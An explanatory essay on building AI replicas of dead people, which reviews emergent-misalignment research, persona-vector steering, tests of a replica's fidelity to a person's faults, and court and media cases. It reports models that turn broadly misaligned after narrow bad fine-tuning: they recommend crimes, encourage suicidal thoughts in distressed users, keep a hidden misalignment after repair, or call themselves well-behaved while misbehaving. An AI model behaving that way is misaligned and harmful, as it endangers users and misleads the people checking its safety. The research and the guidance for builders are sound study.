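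### How bad answers on one subject spread to others

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct contrary to what a model's developers intended. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent for a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

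Training on bad advice can cause the same problem, which makes it more relevant to Henry. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

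Wang and colleagues found that the new training produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it does more than wipe out the old safety training. The model's general training text includes many kinds of speaker, some of them reckless, malicious or sarcastic. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on bad health advice makes such a speaker more likely, because that is an efficient way to predict the advice, and that the same speaker then behaves badly on other subjects. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features. One feature was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. When the researchers amplified this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they suppressed it in the misaligned models, those models behaved better.

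Nadaf tested a related idea in a 14-billion-parameter model and found a small set of internal directions, present before any bad training, that separated reckless speakers from careful ones in four unrelated fields. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to none, and also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Another result fits the theory less well, because models trained on the security-course version of the code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the plain version, although his measurements of the first training step did favour the course version.

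Training on bad medical advice also affects what a model treats as true, not only its manner. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, fine-tuning Llama to play historical figures raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Fine-tuning it on bad medical advice raised the score of denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people responsible by 0.28.

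### Whether Henry's letters would do this

Henry meant his advice kindly, so a model trained on his letters might learn to imitate a loving, misinformed old man instead of a villain. Nobody has tested this with a real person's letters. The findings on subtly wrong advice are not reassuring, because his advice is still wrong, even if its tone is sincere.

The share of bad advice matters more. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers and saw mild misalignment once a quarter of them were wrong. A smaller share is not necessarily safe, since the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent were wrong. If 60 of Henry's 30,000 messages tell relatives to stop taking their medicine, the share is 0.2 per cent, far below both levels. But if the builder trains on only 200 messages, chosen as Henry's most characteristic, and 60 of them are about pills, the share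 is 30 per cent. Repeating rare messages so that the model learns them also raises their share. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that in five small open models, the strength of a trained persona in the field of training often predicted its strength in other fields. If the replica gives a lot of bad medical advice, the builder should therefore test it on other subjects with particular care.

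A real person's letters may also affect a model differently from the artificial answers used in most of these experiments. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. So fine-tuning on harmless letters may weaken a model's good behaviour a little, and a builder should test for that even after removing every letter about pills.

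The damage can be easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues restored almost all of the good behaviour of their model trained on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts resembling the original bad examples. After such a repair, Henry's replica could pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a relative mentioned tablets. Asking the replica about itself would not reliably reveal the problem. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some misaligned models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers and still identified as well-behaved AI systems.

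### Harmless facts about a harmful person

An experiment from late 2025 suggests that removing offensive material from the training data may not be enough to keep a person's faults out of a simulation. Researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. No single fact identified him, but together they did, and the model filled in traits that the facts left out. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes this kind of result as a model taking on a historical figure's persona in unrelated areas, including its answers about ethics and everyday life.

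This can happen without changing the model's weights. Berczi and colleagues put harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After a handful of facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for good conduct on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

Henry is a much weaker case, because the model's training text contains a great deal about Hitler and probably nothing about Henry. The harmless parts of his letters, which reveal his age, town, newspaper and turns of phrase, can only suggest a type of man. If the model associates that type with contempt for immigrants, the replica may express it even though the builder removed every message in which Henry did. Deleting the offensive letters removes the evidence of what he thought, but it doesn't ensure that the replica stays silent on the subject.

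### Measuring and adjusting a trait inside the model

Persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let a builder adjust a trait directly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method begins with a plain description of the trait, such as "irritable". Software uses this to produce two groups of answers, group *P* showing the trait and group *N* showing its opposite. If *h*ᵢ is the model's average activation during answer *i*, the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages:

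*v* = (1/|*P*|) Σ*ᵢ* ∈ *P* *h*ᵢ − (1/|*N*|) Σ*ⱼ* ∈ *N* *h*ⱼ

Everything the two groups have in common, such as the subject of the questions, should roughly cancel out. To steer the model, the software adds α*v* to each activation *h* while the model writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. To measure the trait without changing it, the software calculates how far the activations extend in the direction of *v*. Fine-tuning also shifts a model along such vectors, whether or not its builders intend it, and *Knowingly Wrong* reports a strong correlation between that shift and the trait in the model's answers. Before training, builders can use the vectors to look for passages in their material that are likely to shift the model in an unwanted direction.

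A builder could run Henry's real letters and the replica's drafts through the same open model and compare their irritability. If the drafts were too mild, the builder could raise α until they matched. But the same α would apply to every conversation, so the builder would need a separate setting for each relative.

Steering can also damage the answers. Wang and colleagues found that strong steering made GPT-4o incoherent, so they limited its strength to keep incoherent answers to no more than 10 per cent. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the Assistant, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style, which would be wrong for a simulation of most real people. Nadaf's method of blocking directions during training did the most damage, because the model lost the behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

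Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler method called activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves outside its normal range on the Assistant Axis. They developed it because models drift from the Assistant during long conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users. In one test, Llama gradually drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. This drift matters for deadbots because many of their users are grieving, and a builder can't assume the model will stay polite. Capping reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable. But it also holds a model close to the Assistant, which lacks Henry's temper, so a family that wants both the temper and the protection will have to accept less of one of them.

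### Keeping trained behaviour in its place

A builder can influence how far trained behaviour spreads by choosing the prompt that accompanies the training examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to do things like mention goblins, flatter users or cheat on coding tests, using 15 different prompts. Behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt moved the model from its default persona before training, the more the new behaviour stayed limited to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another).

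This is a reason to train Henry's replica under a detailed prompt about him. Doing so would help keep his manners out of other characters that run on the same model. It would help his family less, because they always talk to the model under that prompt. If the replica learned to give bad advice about pills, it could still give them bad advice about electrical wiring.

Prompting is a weak remedy for a fault the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they added a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26 per cent of them. Similarly, if a builder trains a model on Henry's medical advice and then writes "never give medical advice" in the prompt, the model may still give some.

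### Where to keep the advice about the pills

The alternative is to leave those letters out of the training material and let the model look them up. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of dangerous advice about money or extreme sports in the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it unrelated questions. They presented the advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, with identical wording. The model gave misaligned replies less than 1 per cent of the time when the advice appeared as documents, and about 30 percentage points more often when it appeared as earlier answers.

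The format alone did not protect the model. When the researchers told it to continue the style and attitude of the documents, the bad behaviour came back:

| What the model received | Harmful answers, finance (%) | Harmful answers, sports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions: dangerous documents to consult | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated questions: dangerous documents to continue | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Unrelated questions: safe documents to continue | 0.0 | 0.0 |
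| Related questions: retrieved documents to consult | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Related questions: retrieved documents to continue | 18.8 | 54.5 |

The last two rows, which are the closest to Henry's case, come from a retrieval test in which the search returned a mixture of dangerous and safe documents. "Answer as Henry would, in his style" is an instruction to continue, so a first-person replica that retrieves his letter about the pills resembles the dangerous condition more than the safe one.

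So the builder should keep the medical letters out of the sample messages that show the model how Henry wrote. When a relative mentions medicine, the software can supply the letters as dated documents about Henry, and the builder can prompt the model to report them in the third person: "Henry distrusted doctors and told several relatives to stop their tablets." In two further tests, Liu and colleagues used a system message, an instruction that ranks above the user's, to mark the dangerous text as untrusted evidence. The rate of misaligned replies fell from 40–56 per cent to zero.

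The evidence for this arrangement is good but indirect. Nobody has compared training on one person's letters with retrieving them. The training experiments mostly used thousands of artificial answers, and Liu and colleagues tested advice about money and sports, not medicine. Models also differ. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect from bad examples in the prompt, but Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that such examples caused misalignment in four model families, including Qwen. With a resistant model and only 60 letters about pills among 30,000, either method might be harmless. Retrieval is still the better choice, because the builder can change how the model receives the letters without retraining it.

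## Testing whether the replica is faithful, faults included

Henry's family can't judge a replica just by chatting with it. His daughter might find a kinder Henry convincing, and her brother a harsher one. Researchers have mostly tested replicas by comparing their answers with the person's own and by asking people who know the person to tell the two apart. A replica that has lost the person's faults can score well on both tests, so a family that cares about the faults has to test for them directly.

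### Agreement with the person's own answers

The simplest test is to ask the person and the replica the same questions. Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans in 2024, used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They first dropped 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview, so that a replica couldn't repeat an answer. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

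People don't always agree with themselves, however. When participants took the survey again about two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to expect a replica to predict people better than they repeat themselves, so Park and colleagues defined a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = replica's accuracy / person's own consistency

A score of 1 means that the replica predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, replicas built from interviews scored 0.83, those built from interviews and surveys together scored 0.86, and those built from demographic facts alone scored 0.74. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for the 2026 revision, and their replicas built from interviews and surveys got 72.8 per cent of the answers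 right. Dividing by 79.5 gives a score of 0.92.

That result sounds almost perfect because the scale is generous. A single "replica" that gave the most common answers for all 1,052 people would be right 59.3 per cent of the time and score 0.75. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over that 59.3 per cent. People's own consistency was 79.5 per cent, which leaves 20.2 points to gain. The replicas built from interviews and surveys gained 13.5 of them, about two-thirds, while replicas built from demographic facts gained only 1.1.

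Even the stricter measure can miss a fault, because it is an average. If five of the 150 questions would have revealed a prejudice, a replica that got all five wrong would lose only 3.3 points.

Predicting someone's survey answers is also different from predicting their behaviour. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Henry's temper was part of how he behaved, so a replica that fills in a questionnaire as he would have might still treat his niece quite differently from the way he did.

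Henry can't take a survey twice, but the replica's builder could look for subjects on which he gave an opinion in two different letters. Suppose there are 40, and he agreed with himself on 36 of them. If the replica, without access to those letters, matches the opinion in the earlier letter on 27, its normalised accuracy is 27/36, or 0.75. This score is too generous if the letters are years apart, because every real change of mind lowers Henry's consistency and so raises the score.

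### High accuracy from a generic replica

The replicas that Peng and colleagues studied in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) had done well by this measure, reaching 71.7 per cent accuracy in an earlier test, about 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They registered the 164 outcomes in advance, so nobody could later pick out the favourable ones.

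They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − replica's answer| / range of the scale

If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A second measure, the correlation across people for each outcome, shows whether people who score higher than others also have replicas that score higher. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

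| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 on accuracy, so accuracy figures make the replicas look better than they are. The correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the replicas captured roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version achieved a correlation above 0.232.

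The last two rows show that correlation can rise while accuracy hardly changes. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Replicas built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while more detailed replicas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by 1, but only the detailed replicas put the two people in the right order. For the same reason, a replica of Henry could be reliably ruder than a replica of his gentle sister and still be much milder than Henry.

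Peng and colleagues name five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: replicas resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: replicas rely too heavily on demographic facts.
- Representation bias: replicas are more accurate for people who are better educated, richer and politically moderate.
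- Ideological bias: replicas are more trusting of other people than their originals are, and more comfortable with technology.
- Hyper-rationality: replicas know too much and reason too well. They tended to get factual questions right even when their originals did not.

Several of these would change Henry's faults. Hyper-rationality might correct his beliefs about pills, and a trusting replica would have less of his contempt for strangers. The correlation was also significantly lower on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Replicas seemed to lean towards that answer, which fits the effect of assistant training.

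Better material reduces some of these problems. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including some of Peng's, and found that adding interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of them. For example, the spread of the replicas' answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread. Hyper-rationality in the economic games did not shrink.

Scores also depend on how closely the test resembles the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann built replicas of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 other questions from it. Their best replicas reached 78.8 per cent accuracy, and the highest correlation was 0.59, three times Peng's, probably because Peng's studies covered new subjects. A builder should therefore test Henry's replica on the subjects his family will raise.

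Replicas of people with strong traits need a separate check. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concluded from personality scores that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual, because guessing near the average works well for most people. Henry's temper was far from average, so such a guess would miss it. In *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), replicas of customers came within half a point of the real people on a five-point scale for every major personality trait except neuroticism, which covers anger and anxiety. The replicas were polite by default, though the researchers could make them angrier.

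### Recognition by people who knew the person

Recognition tests can measure whether a replica passes for a human being or for one particular human being. Brunet draws this distinction, and Guo and colleagues found a large gap between the two. They collected a volunteer's real replies to 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions, and mixed each with replies from five versions of the replica. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile ranked the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any other, while the strangers significantly preferred one version of the replica to the real person. A company that tests its replicas only on strangers therefore learns little about what a family will notice.

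Shi and colleagues used live conversation instead. A participant chatted for three minutes with a hidden partner, who was either someone they knew or a replica of that person, and then guessed which it was. The study had 114 participants and used replicas of 12 people.

| Partner | Judged to be the real person (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona prompt and memory | 5.4 |
| Best prompted model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), with memory | 25.0 |
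| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, without memory | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with memory | 44.4 |
| The real person | 70.5 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others, because participants mistook their real acquaintances for AI three times in ten. They recognized the prompted models by their excessive polish and enthusiasm, and the fine-tuned ones by their sudden changes of subject.

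In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, the replica competed against a person. The researchers first ran thirty rounds with only people, in which one friend imitated another. Judges picked the real friend in 17 rounds, or 57 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In later rounds with a replica of the lead author, the judge chose the replica over a friend who was also imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author himself over the replica in 13 of 20.

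Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, runs from 40 to 89 per cent for the first and from 43 to 82 per cent for the second. So the study doesn't show that the replica imitates him better than his friends do. It also doesn't show that the replica is as good as the real man, because 20 rounds could easily fail to detect an advantage for him. If the true rate at which judges recognised him were 65 per cent, a study would need about 90 rounds to have a good chance of showing it.

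In the earliest of these studies, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Experts on his work succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance and the 80 per cent the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

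All four recognition studies used models that are now old, so current replicas might fool more people. Shi's participants talked to a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Guo's replica used one of similar size. The findings about what the judges paid attention to are likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Sounding like someone without sharing their judgements

Wellyanto and colleagues asked the players in the all-human rounds how they had told people apart, and sorted the answers into twelve kinds of clue. Most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as emojis, how organised someone seemed and how sociable they seemed. Players rarely mentioned values or preferences. They had little reason to, because the conversations were about rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train and defusing a bomb in a museum. A replica of Henry could discuss all three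 without revealing what he thought of immigrants.

One judge did notice that the replica lacked one of the author's faults. He called his partner incompetent, got no reaction, and said that the real author "would've pushed back". More often, judges who recognized the replica complained that it overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times.

A replica can match a person's style without matching their opinions, or the reverse, because fine-tuning mostly supplies style and retrieval mostly supplies opinions. In one example, Guo and colleagues asked whether the volunteer was drawn to big cities or small ones, and the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned replica called it a tough question, said that both had their appeal and asked what the other person thought. A replica with memory but no fine-tuning leaned towards big cities, like the volunteer, but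 added that it sometimes wanted a quiet small town. Judges ranked the evasive reply slightly above the one that matched the volunteer's opinion.

Overall, the friends preferred the fine-tuned replica to the one with retrieval alone in 61 per cent of comparisons, even though retrieval was better at reproducing opinions. They also preferred a replica that combined the two methods to the one with fine-tuning alone, again in 61 per cent. If Henry's family chose between the two single-method replicas by asking "Which sounds more like him?", it might pick the one that was worse at reproducing his opinions.

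*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that richer profiles helped prompt-based replicas write stories that better conveyed a person's personality, but did not bring the writing closer to that person's style. Humans named specific people, places and things more often than any of the replicas did, however much information the models had.

Experts can also mistake a machine's answer for the person's own. On two of the ten questions in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, the experts chose at least one machine answer more often than Dennett's. An expert's choice therefore doesn't prove that the person gave that answer.

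Another problem with using a recognition test for Henry is that his relatives have their own ideas of who he was deep down. A builder can still ask them whether the replica captures his manner, by showing them its replies next to passages of his that they have never read. But if his daughter picks a gentle reply the replica made up over a harsh passage that is really his, her choice shows what she believes about her father, and the builder shouldn't adjust the replica to match.

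### Measuring how often a fault appears

Henry was hostile to immigrants on some occasions and said nothing against them on others, so a single reply, vile or kind, can't prove whether a replica is faithful or softened. Brunet's standard of matching the right proportions suggests comparing rates. The numbers in the following test are invented.

Suppose the builder finds 400 conversations in Henry's record that touch on immigration. Before building anything, the builder picks 200 at random and withholds them from the replica. The opening of each, up to Henry's first reply, becomes a test. A tester plays the other person and keeps the conversation about as long as the original, because a longer one would give the replica more chances to be hostile. Two candidate replicas, A and B, each take all 200 tests.

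The builder also needs a written definition of a hostile remark. It might cover any remark that insults immigrants or attributes a bad quality to them as a group, but not complaints about immigration policy. Two people who never knew Henry then read all the transcripts, his and the replicas', in random order and without labels. Each marks every conversation independently, so the builder can see how often they disagree. They settle the disagreements before they learn which transcripts are Henry's.

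They find hostile remarks in 60 of Henry's 400 conversations, 2 of A's 200 and 90 of B's 200. Each rate is uncertain because another set of conversations would have given a slightly different count. If *x* of *n* conversations are hostile and *p* = *x*/*n*, the Wilson interval, which Wellyanto and colleagues also used, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For Henry, *p* is 0.15 and *n* is 400, which gives (0.1548 ± 0.0353)/1.0096, or 11.8 to 18.8 per cent. A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give replica A a lower limit below zero, which is impossible.

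| | Hostile conversations | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Difference from Henry, with interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 60 of 400 | 15.0 | 11.8 to 18.8 | |
| Replica A | 2 of 200 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 3.6 | −14 (−18 to −10) |
| Replica B | 90 of 200 | 45.0 | 38.3 to 51.9 | +30 (+22 to +38) |

The last column combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates using Newcombe's standard method. Replica A is softened. It is hostile about one-fifteenth as often as Henry was, and the top of its interval is far below the bottom of his. Replica B is a caricature, hostile three times as often as Henry. A relative who remembers his worst outbursts might find B more convincing than A, although B's rate is twice as many points away from his true rate.

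Ten conversations would be too few for the test, because a replica exactly as hostile as Henry would have a 20 per cent chance (0.85¹⁰) of saying nothing hostile in any of them. A replica also doesn't pass just because the test finds no significant difference, since a small enough test will never find one. The family should decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept. If a replica made hostile remarks in 30 of 200 conversations, exactly Henry's rate, the interval for the difference would still run from about −6 to +6 points, so the builder would need more conversations to show that the replica is within 5 points of Henry.

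### Matching the rate in the wrong conversations

A replica can match Henry's overall rate of hostility and still misrepresent him. Suppose 150 of the 400 conversations were with his brother, and 54 of those were hostile, while only 6 of the 250 with other people were. Henry's rate was then 36 per cent with his brother and 2.4 per cent with everyone else. A replica that is hostile 15 per cent of the time with everyone would match the total. But it would be hostile less than half as often as Henry was with his brother, and about six times as often with everyone else, including his grandchildren. The builder should therefore compare rates for each listener, or at least for each group of listeners.

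The hostile conversations may also not be independent. If 40 of the 60 came from a single month-long quarrel, the intervals in the table are too narrow. Counting each quarrel once would reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but it would leave fewer cases to compare.

Raters could also score the severity of each hostile remark from 1 to 5, since a replica might be hostile as often as Henry was but replace his cold asides with shouted abuse, as models did when they played villains. The test also needs some conversations that have nothing to do with immigration, because a replica that brings up immigrants while discussing fishing has a fault that Henry may not have had.

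The same method works for Henry's other faults if the tester changes the situation. The tester can contradict the replica to test his temper, or mention a prescription to test his medical advice. The tests should cover his good qualities too. Henry often apologised after losing his temper, so a replica that loses its temper as often as he did but never apologises is harsher than he was.

A perfect result would show only that the replica matches the record. If Henry made his worst remarks only at dinner, 15 per cent is too low for the man himself, and no test based on his letters can reveal that. Relatives' accounts of particular dinners might reveal it, but they won't provide a reliable rate.

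A family that has openly chosen a softened Henry can run the same test, but with a target of no hostile remarks in the 200 conversations. The family would also count how often the replica invents a friendly opinion when it should say that it is leaving something out. Even if the replica makes no hostile remarks in the test, the true rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. The builder should never add the 200 openings to the replica's material, and should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

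## Setting rules for cruel, prejudiced or dangerous answers

A builder can test how often a replica repeats Henry's faults, but the family still has to decide what the replica should say when one comes up. They have options besides having it imitate him or refuse to answer, and the best one depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

### Seven possible responses

Suppose an adult granddaughter mentions that her doctor has prescribed blood-pressure tablets and asks the replica what it thinks. Henry's letters contain his usual advice. These are some possible replies, with invented quotations:

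| Response | Reply |
|---|---|
| Repeat the record with its source | "I binned mine and never felt better." (Letter to his brother, May 2004) |
| Say it afresh in the first person | "Bin them, love. They only want your money." |
| Decline in character | "I'm not getting into that." |
| Step into the third person | "Henry distrusted doctors and told several relatives to stop their tablets." |
| Add a correction | The same, followed by "He was wrong about this. Please talk to your doctor before you stop." |
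| Omit silently | "How's your mother keeping?" |
| Replace silently | "You take them, and listen to your doctor." |

If the replica repeats the letter, the granddaughter can check it and see that Henry was writing to his brother in 2004, so she is less likely to take his words as advice to her. Spitale and Germani suggest preventing misrepresentation by restricting replicas to a person's recorded words or by giving the family a veto over the output. But a replica that could only quote couldn't answer most new questions.

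Only a newly generated reply in the first person lets the family hear Henry's temper in conversation. It is also the riskiest way to pass on advice, because if the advice is dangerous, the granddaughter hears it from a man she loved, in words he never used.

A replica that declines to answer in character can misrepresent Henry. He never backed away from an argument about doctors, and a granddaughter who hears "I'm not getting into that" may conclude that he was discreet. A notice such as "This replica doesn't give medical advice in Henry's voice" is more honest because it makes clear that the builder set the limit.

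The replica can switch to the third person and report what Henry thought without acting it out. This interrupts the conversation. The model may also summarise him badly, so the reply should link to the letter.

A correction adds information that Henry's letters lack, such as the risk of a dangerous rebound when patients suddenly stop some blood-pressure medicines, including clonidine and beta blockers. The correction should not be in Henry's voice, since "I was wrong about those tablets" would be an invented change of mind. Corrections work better for factual errors than for rudeness. If the software added a short lecture to every insult, the family would soon stop reading its corrections and miss the warning about the tablets.

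The replica can harmlessly leave out Henry's views on immigration when nobody has asked about them, such as in a conversation about fishing. But if the granddaughter asks a direct question and the replica changes the subject, she can't tell whether Henry had no opinion or the builder removed it.

Silently replacing Henry's answer gives her good medical advice, but it also leads her to believe that he trusted doctors. The replica can give the same advice without attributing it to him. Like any silent softening, the replacement is acceptable only if she agreed to it in advance.

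### Nazi leaders who apologised

In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with about 20,000 people from the past. The simulated Heinrich Himmler expressed regret for the Holocaust, and the simulated Joseph Goebbels denied hating Jews. The real Himmler told SS officers in 1943 that exterminating the Jews was a glorious page in their history. Both men killed themselves in May 1945 without showing any such remorse. Assistant training, which makes models polite, probably explains these replies.

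A pupil uses such an app to learn what Himmler was like, so portraying him as remorseful defeats its purpose. The pupil probably can't recognise the mistake, which makes a murderer look better than he was and is unfair to his victims. Softening the portrayal does more harm here than it would in a family's private replica of Henry, because his relatives remember him.

A more faithful first-person Himmler would not be a good solution, because it would write new antisemitic propaganda and adapt it to each pupil's questions. A teacher can teach the facts with dated quotations from Himmler's speeches and a third-person narrator who explains them. Teachers could reasonably disagree about less extreme figures. Some would let a slave-owning politician speak in the first person about his farm and his elections. Others would object that pupils would come to like him before they learned about the people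 he owned.

### Christopher Pelkey's forgiveness in court

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing things to say at the sentencing, but kept hearing what her brother would say when she sat down to write, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. She wrote a script for an AI avatar of him. At the hearing, the avatar introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness, and suggested that in another life the two men could have been friends. The family was angry and wanted the maximum sentence, as PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar* (2025) reported. Wales seems to have aimed for fidelity, since she made the avatar more forgiving than the family was.

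The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and called the forgiveness genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, although the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Wales later said she had meant to sway him, according to Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026).

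On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and because it agreed with something he had written, which another brother read in court. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its maker. The judges answered that the video presented what she imagined as his own thoughts, and that "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to its real footage of Pelkey. According to Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026), they could not determine how the video had affected the sentence, but they found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the sentencing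 fundamentally unfair.

The avatar was not fair to Horcasitas, even though it was clearly labelled, its message was kind, and Pelkey might well have said much the same. The kindness may even have hurt Horcasitas, since a forgiving victim is more sympathetic.

Speaking in the third person would have avoided most of the problem. If Wales says "my brother would have forgiven you", a judge can weigh it as the belief of a loving sister. She told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing.

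Spitale and Germani had already argued against this use of a replica, for a different reason. Being killed might have changed Pelkey's outlook, and no record from his lifetime could include that experience. They therefore consider the avatar's fidelity too doubtful for a courtroom, where fidelity is crucial.

### Joaquin Oliver on television

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents, who campaign for gun control, had an AI replica of him made. According to Spitale and Germani, they first used it privately, to hear their son's voice again. In 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public, and it called for stronger gun laws.

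The simulation said nothing cruel or dangerous, but a dead teenager is hard to argue with. Opponents of gun control might reasonably feel that they were debating his parents without being able to answer them. A 17-year-old's messages also can't show what he would have thought about legislation at 25, though his parents are probably right that he would have agreed with them.

Spitale and Germani would limit replicas to private use and rule out political persuasion. That may be too strict, since the parents have a strong claim to speak about their son's death and Acosta's audience could know that it was watching an AI. But having the replica speak as their son adds little to the argument except authority that nobody can check. In a public campaign, the parents could play real recordings of him and say in their own voices what they believe he would have wanted. At home, they can reasonably use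 the replica as they like.

### CarynAI

In May 2023, the American influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a replica of herself that fans could talk to as a virtual girlfriend for a dollar a minute. The company Forever Voices built it from her videos and GPT-4. Within weeks, it was having sexually explicit conversations that Marjorie said she had not intended, and she and the company tried to stop them.

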